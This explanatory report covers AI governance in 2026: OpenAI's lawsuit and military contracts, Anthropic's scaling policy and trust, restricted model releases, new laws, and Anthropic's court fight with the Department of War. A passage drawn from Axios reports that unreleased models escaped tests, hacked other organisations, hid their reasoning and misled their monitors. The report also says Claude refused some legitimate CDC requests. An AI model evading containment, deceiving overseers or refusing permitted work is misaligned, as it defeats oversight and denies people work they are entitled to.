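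He asked the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the foundation, according to Ruwitch (2026). These remedies were much more drastic than anything the attorneys general had sought.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May a jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal, according to Al Jazeera's *Elon Musk loses US lawsuit against OpenAI*.

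The case was decided on a deadline, so the verdict did not vindicate OpenAI's conduct. It left open the main issue of whether the founders' exchanges with Musk created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman broke it (Fortune, 2026). The verdict showed how little even the richest man in the world can do as a donor once a charity has changed course, and it leaves the attorneys general as the outsiders best placed to enforce OpenAI's mission.

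### From a ban on military work to a defence contract

OpenAI's usage policy once prohibited "military and warfare" uses, along with weapons development. On 10 January 2024 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the phrase. Customers still could not use its models to develop or use weapons or to harm people. OpenAI described the new wording as clearer, and the change attracted attention only when The Intercept reported it two days later. The company then said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure software, which the old wording seemed to rule out.

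There is a reasonable case for the revision, since a blanket ban would have covered even an army hospital's paperwork. But outsiders could easily check the ban because they needed to know only who the customer was. To check the new rule, they need to know what the customer is doing, which armed forces rarely disclose.

OpenAI moved closer to military work over the next 18 months. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA, to its board. That December it agreed to help the weapons maker Anduril improve systems for defending troops against drones, and described the work as purely defensive. In June 2025 the Department of Defense awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI emphasised health care for service members and cyber defence, and said that every use had to comply with its policies.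 It signed a broader agreement with the department in 2026.

OpenAI could make these changes to its rules on military use without outside approval. Its charter does not mention armed forces, and neither do the conditions that California and Delaware imposed in 2025. The foundation must notify California before it consents to moving the headquarters out of the state, but it does not have to give notice before the company changes its rules on military use.

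### Removing a chief executive, a general or a president

Truman had an easier time dismissing General MacArthur in 1951 than OpenAI's directors had dismissing Altman. MacArthur was a war hero, and most Americans told pollsters that they disapproved of his dismissal, but General Matthew Ridgway took over at once and the troops in Korea kept following orders. The troops could not lawfully resign, whereas most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs.

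However, a chief executive is at the top of a company, so a president may be a fairer comparison than a general, who has a superior.

| Person in charge | Who can remove them | How fast | Cost in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | The company's board, which the foundation appoints | Within a day | In 2023, a threatened walkout by nearly all the staff, and seats lost by three of the four directors who voted for it |
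| An American general in command | The president or the secretary of war | Within a day | Political anger, but the command continues to function |
| The US president | Congress, by impeachment and conviction. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can suspend the president's powers | Weeks or months for impeachment, hours for a suspension | Unknown, because neither has ever removed a president |

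OpenAI's rules make its chief executive much easier to remove than a US president, and Congress has never removed one through impeachment. The rules failed because the directors depended on employees and a business partner who preferred Altman. When a president dismisses a general, military law requires everyone else to stay at their posts. This helps civilians control officers, but it also obliges troops to stay when the president behaves badly. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, were as free to quit over Altman's conduct as over the board's.

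The staff may not have this power for long. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that its systems could be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If that happens, the work would continue without the staff. A board could then dismiss a popular chief executive without fearing that the company would collapse, and a chief executive could ignore 700 signatures.

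## How developers decide whether to release their strongest models

Several times a year, the leaders of an AI company decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. At OpenAI the chief executive decides, and a committee can overrule him. Anthropic has published its procedure in detail. It rewrote the procedure in 2026, partly because of competition, so its case shows how such rules can change under pressure.

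### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

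The original policy required Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic first used its third level of safeguards in May 2025. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons.

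In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until it had safeguards that reduced the risk to an acceptable level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that if Anthropic could not provide those safeguards, it had to pause development as well as release.

The rules depended on tests of whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the tests were often inconclusive. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that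 a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
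| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing protections or improve them | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams could not do much more harm by using or stealing the model |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Meet a higher standard, which would stop even well-resourced attackers |
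| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the model's behaviour and how the company monitors it | Make a strong case that the model will not do this |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, including AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, and research much stronger security | Protect the model from leading states and from the developer's own staff, up to and including the chief executive |

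The final recommendation directly addresses the risk that a developer's leader could misuse a very powerful system. But it is advice to the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't.

Under the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff write a risk report every three to six months, and at least 200 employees see it in full. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. This somewhat resembles the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear missile, except that one of these two people runs the company that employs the other.

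### The promise to pause

Anthropic dropped its earlier promise mainly because it thought a pause by one company might not make the world safer. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

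Anthropic had other reasons too. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade competitors or governments to act, and federal politicians were more interested in economic growth than in safety. Companies might also be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place on their own. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. This is a good argument for giving the state a role in guarding the strongest models, whoever decides how to use them.

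Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. It makes no promise about a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. In April 2026 it added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which does not commit it to pausing.

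Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

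In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly, gave its reasons, and had always said it would revise the policy. Quietly lowering the thresholds would have been worse. But a promise to pause is useful only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise just as its models were approaching the thresholds at which it might have had to pause. The company does not really dispute the timing, since it said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

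Anthropic faced the criticism again in November, when it was about to list its shares. On 18 November the non-profit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped promise. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

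Anthropic's prospectus gives the accusation some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads it as a business plan centered on AI that improves itself, in which the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Still, that Anthropic fell short of its promise does not mean its competitors are safer.

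### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to keep Anthropic's management to its mission. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four out of seven.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees in office in October 2026, when a fifth seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance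 body rather than a safety body.

The trust has only a small part in ordinary release decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report, then tell the board and the trust what they have decided. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a report and reject the proposed reviewers. Under the February policy, the board had to consult the trust about changes to the framework but did not need its consent.

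If the trustees objected to a release, they could replace directors, and the board could then dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. This would carry the same risk of a staff revolt. The trust also needs to fill its board seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, noted in early October that one of the trust's four seats was vacant. The trust's directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and under the rules at the time the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

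Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The share lapses only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the founders remain in the company that holds it. Their control protects Anthropic from investors who want faster growth, but also leaves investors unable to restrain the founders. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees, the first of whom the founders helped to choose.

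Outsiders cannot fully judge the trust because its founding agreement is secret. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust can block important company decisions under terms Anthropic has not disclosed. Mowshowitz believes the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust is a much less useful check on the chief executive if the people he is supposed to protect cannot find out when it applies or who can remove it.

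### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It announced that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A tool that finds such flaws can help engineers repair them, but it can also help criminals and spies break in. Anthropic therefore gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before others exploited them.

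Anthropic chose the participants. The first included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose software and data centres much of the world relies on. By early June, Anthropic had added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported around the same time that the company had still not released Mythos widely.

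The US government did not have to approve any of this and seems to have learned of the model late. Dave Kasten, quoted by Transformer, said that Anthropic's staff used Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew about it. Anthropic wanted to work with the government, and Amodei later went to the White House to discuss the model, even though his company was in a legal dispute with the Department of War. The restricted release was meant to help defenders, but by June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for offensive hacking, possibly with several Anthropic employees working inside the agency.

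The release is still good evidence of restraint. Anthropic gave up sales in a competitive market, and software companies got time to repair flaws they had missed for years. The release is less reassuring about accountability, because a private company decided who would be protected first. A hospital or water company outside the programme depended on its suppliers being in it. The programme included Amazon and Google, which own stakes in Anthropic. There were obvious technical reasons to include them, but no public body checked whether Anthropic had left out anyone who needed access more.

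### Models that never leave the company

A model that is hard to control inside the company remains dangerous even if its release is restricted. Mills (2026) reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain, and some have hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

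The employees disagree about what to do. Some expect to find a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models. They have also debated whether to keep the strongest models for internal use and sell only products built with them. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show how common these views are. But the companies' replies did not contradict the article. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

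According to Mills, some of the worst cases of AI agents escaping from tests and hacking other organisations involved unreleased models. A framework that focuses on release would have applied too late to prevent them, because the harm occurred while the developers were still deciding whether the models were safe.

Keeping a model internal also gives its developer an advantage over everyone else. If the company can use the model to do research, find security flaws or build its next model, it gains much of the model's power without deciding whether to release it.

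### The discovery of weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so engineers cannot fix them by correcting a faulty program. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected because they rely on different mathematics.

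Both companies told the US government before they told the public, and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates. On 2 December the government called for a faster move to the newer standards, and the companies plan to complete theirs in the first half of 2027. They are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

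The companies behaved much as a responsible government laboratory would have. They also had far more influence than the atomic scientists of 1945, whose petition never reached Truman, because the companies owned the models and could take their findings straight to officials.

One concern is that the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so telling the American government first could let its spies exploit a weakness before others repair it. There is no public evidence that this happened. Another concern is that two companies and one government made a decision that affected everyone who uses the internet. Wider consultation would have increased the risk of a leak, so some secrecy was probably unavoidable. The companies also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, so their silence may not keep the weaknesses secret for long.

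### The executive order and the law

Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to give officials up to 30 days of early access to some models. OpenAI promptly said it would comply.

Trump had called off an earlier signing of the order at the last minute. According to Transformer, officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then revived it against the wishes of David Sacks, who had led the opposition. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the order was "teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime" and that the administration was keeping the details classified. Kasten thought the 30-day period was a reasonable compromise, but that it was more important for the government to learn about powerful models that companies use internally. The case of Mythos supports his view, since officials would not have learned about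 its month of internal use from pre-release access.

OpenAI wants the government to go further in one respect. In the same week, it proposed requiring the government's AI testing centre to evaluate the most capable models, without giving it the power to "approve or block deployments". Officials would know more about the models, but companies would still decide whether to release them.

American state laws require developers to make disclosures, but not to get permission to release a model. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main ones, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) covers the European Union's AI Act.

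| Law | Takes effect | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Large developers commission independent audits every year, starting in 2028 |
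| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes, so the embarrassment of a public violation would probably matter more than the fine. These laws make it harder for a developer to abandon its framework quietly, but each developer still writes its own, so a state could enforce only the terms the developer chose, even if they were weak.

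A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would change this. Their June draft would require regular audits by federally licensed organisations, which would judge both whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it followed them. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final version would require companies to do what the auditors considered necessary. In exchange, the bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Transformer doubted that it would pass, because House Democrats opposed it and Republican leaders were sceptical.

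The EU has the strongest legal power over release because it can keep a model off a very large market, but it cannot stop an American company from building the model or selling it elsewhere. It may also be unable to control testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI over the hacks. However, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the hacks happened, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

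### How much the developer still decides

In the United States, the developer, and mainly its chief executive, still decides whether to release a model. The government has gained indirect influence over this decision. It can offer contracts, ask for early access or demand export licences, as the Commerce Department reportedly did for Mythos. A company that needs officials' goodwill may comply without an order. This can make a reckless release less likely, but it also lets officials seek favours in private, through informal requests that voters and courts cannot easily review.

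Developers have even more freedom before release. They choose what to train, when to start using it and which employees can use it, and none of the laws above requires them to get permission first. Amodei and Altman can use a stronger model to help build the next one without a superior's approval or a budget from Congress, both of which a military commander would need to test a new weapon.

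## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War

AI companies decide whether to release a model, but they have to agree with each customer on how it can be used. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors, and two courts have disagreed about whether they acted lawfully. No other developer has clashed so directly with military leaders over who sets the limits on a model.

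### The contract and the two refused uses

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out much of the history, as facts that neither side disputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 they began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, the same maximum that OpenAI had won a month earlier.

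By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking. But they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling in the case by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives an example of autonomous warfare: Claude could identify a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack exist and launch the weapon.

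In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

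Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he told officials to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. He made the change in a section where he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The rule applied to every supplier, so Anthropic's politics cannot explain how the dispute began, though they may have contributed to its escalation.

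Amodei argued that Claude was not safe for autonomous warfare because it was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also thought it was unsafe for mass surveillance because it might collect more information about Americans than the agency using it intended. In an email on 15 January, he told Michael that his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

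He also had a non-technical objection to surveillance. Anthropic believed AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies can buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts only have time to study a little of it, but a model could combine all of it into a profile of each citizen.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare would disappear if Claude became reliable enough, but its legal objection to surveillance would become stronger as Claude improved. Anthropic probably knows better than anyone whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer. It has no special authority on how much privacy Americans should have, although it may notice before Congress does that a law no longer protects them.

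### The deadline and the blacklisting

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency.

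Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first. Using it would imply that Claude is too important to do without, which is hard to reconcile with the other threat's premise that Claude is too dangerous to use.

Using the Defense Production Act would have affected control of AI much more than the designation did. Normally, a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only go elsewhere. Under the act, the government would have decided how the model was used, while Anthropic still owned it and did the work. It is unclear whether the act would let a president rewrite a developer's usage policy or make the developer retrain a model that refuses certain tasks. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court has had to rule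 on either question.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said he could not "in good conscience" agree to the two uses. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition.

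A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no business that deals with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would have forced Amazon and Google to choose between the Pentagon and a company they partly own.

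The justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum on the risk that Anthropic posed. Michael wrote it on 2 March, while he was still negotiating with Amodei, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic received notice of the designation on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

The government later described the designation more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the department told them not to. But more than 100 business customers had already told Anthropic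 they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

### What Anthropic could actually control

Hegseth's accusation about a veto partly concerns what Anthropic was technically able to do. Once Anthropic had supplied a model to the department or one of its main contractors, it could not change the model, shut it down or read what officials typed into it. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before deciding whether to install it.

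The prohibitions on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were therefore only promises in a contract. If an officer had broken them, Anthropic would probably have found out from a whistleblower or a newspaper. It could then have sued or declined to supply the next model. Its rights resembled the Atomic Energy Commission's nominal custody of the largest nuclear bombs in the late 1950s.

Michael's memorandum nonetheless warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He repeated the warning in a sworn statement on 17 March, but a second statement a week later covered only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, though they had no evidence that it had ever tried to.

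The government did have better arguments. Anthropic trains values and refusals into Claude before delivery, so some of them remain wherever the model is used. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that works with dangerous germs. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a commander could reasonably ask whether a model that refuses a question about disease might also refuse a request during a battle.

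Michael also said that in a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. If this is accurate, it is the best evidence for the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, since there would be no time to call the company during a missile attack. Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, because the prohibition would otherwise have had no exceptions.

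In the last incident, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in an overseas military operation, and Michael took the question as a challenge to a use the contract allowed. Amodei told the department before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to the use, and nobody has identified any step the company took to stop it.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. Challenges to one go to a trial court, and challenges to the other go directly to the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, Judge Lin blocked the measures challenged there on 26 March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

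The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The First Amendment protected Amodei's public arguments about military AI, and officials had left written evidence that they were punishing him for making them. In his announcement, Hegseth complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

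Government lawyers replied that the department would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern. The first mention of a designation came after newspapers reported the disagreement. She also thought that officials who feared sabotage would not have threatened to compel Anthropic to supply them, continued negotiating after the designation, or discussed working together on Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos.

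Lin then considered the law behind the designation, which Congress passed out of concern about attacks on military computer systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. She read it as covering hidden acts and found that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Nothing in the record showed that he had considered milder measures, and the risk assessment should have come from the department's intelligence under secretary rather than the man negotiating the contract. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the designation.

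The government did not defend Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the department free to stop buying Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported at the time that the government would probably appeal.

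Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, agreed with Lin that judges must be able to review national security claims. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Motive is the least certain part of Lin's ruling, because Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised the department at the same time. The government had to show that it would have taken the same measures over the refusal alone, and it could not. This is a sound way to decide a lawsuit, but a historian might conclude that officials were angry about both the refusal and the criticism.

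### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which the government made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage an information system or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so the government did not have to call Anthropic an adversary.

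Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. The argument about the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

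The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On who should weigh the dangers of a new technology, the majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" the balance (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

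| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A statute on military systems, which covers sabotage by "an adversary" | The 2018 act, which covers manipulation by "any person" |
| Other measures under review | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
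| Evidence of a risk | No real reason to expect sabotage | Refusals built into Claude, and doubts about whether it would perform |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late, because nothing justified acting first | Prompt, with a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards |
| Result | The government must drop all three measures | The designation stands |

The two rulings are partly compatible, because a government may be entitled to remove a product from its own systems but not to organise a boycott of the company that makes it. But the judges interpreted much the same events in opposite ways. Lin asked whether Anthropic would secretly sabotage its own product, while Katsas asked whether Claude might fail to do what the department wanted, which is much easier to show.

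The D.C. Circuit majority's standard for a supply-chain risk may be too easy to meet. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and nobody can fully predict any of them. In Judge Lin's court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The majority's reasoning could therefore apply to OpenAI or Google if either disagreed with the department. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that the ruling widens the meaning of a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier objected that the court had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

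In the majority's defence, judges are poorly placed to predict how a model will behave in combat. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation while they heard the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of managing military procurement from a courtroom during a war.

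Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had openly criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, dissented in September. Clearinghouse summarises her dissent as arguing that Anthropic did meet the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. That would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary probably omits a "not". George H. W. Bush, a Republican, appointed Henderson, so the split was not along party lines.

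On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026), that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. The court had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

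### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth was right that he had other vendors. Elon Musk's xAI agreed in February to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own deal on 27 February, hours after the government cut off Anthropic.

OpenAI also accepted all lawful uses, but said that its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. It would run the models on its own cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. Critics thought the wording on surveillance was too loose, and within days OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei had already dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked.

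Google's April contract for classified work also allows any lawful use. It reportedly states that the department should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions.

A limit that depends on existing law or policy is weaker than the one Anthropic wanted, because the government can change that law or policy. The department wrote its own policy on human judgement in autonomous weapons and could rewrite it without asking Congress. A company that had accepted this kind of clause would have little basis for objecting to the change.

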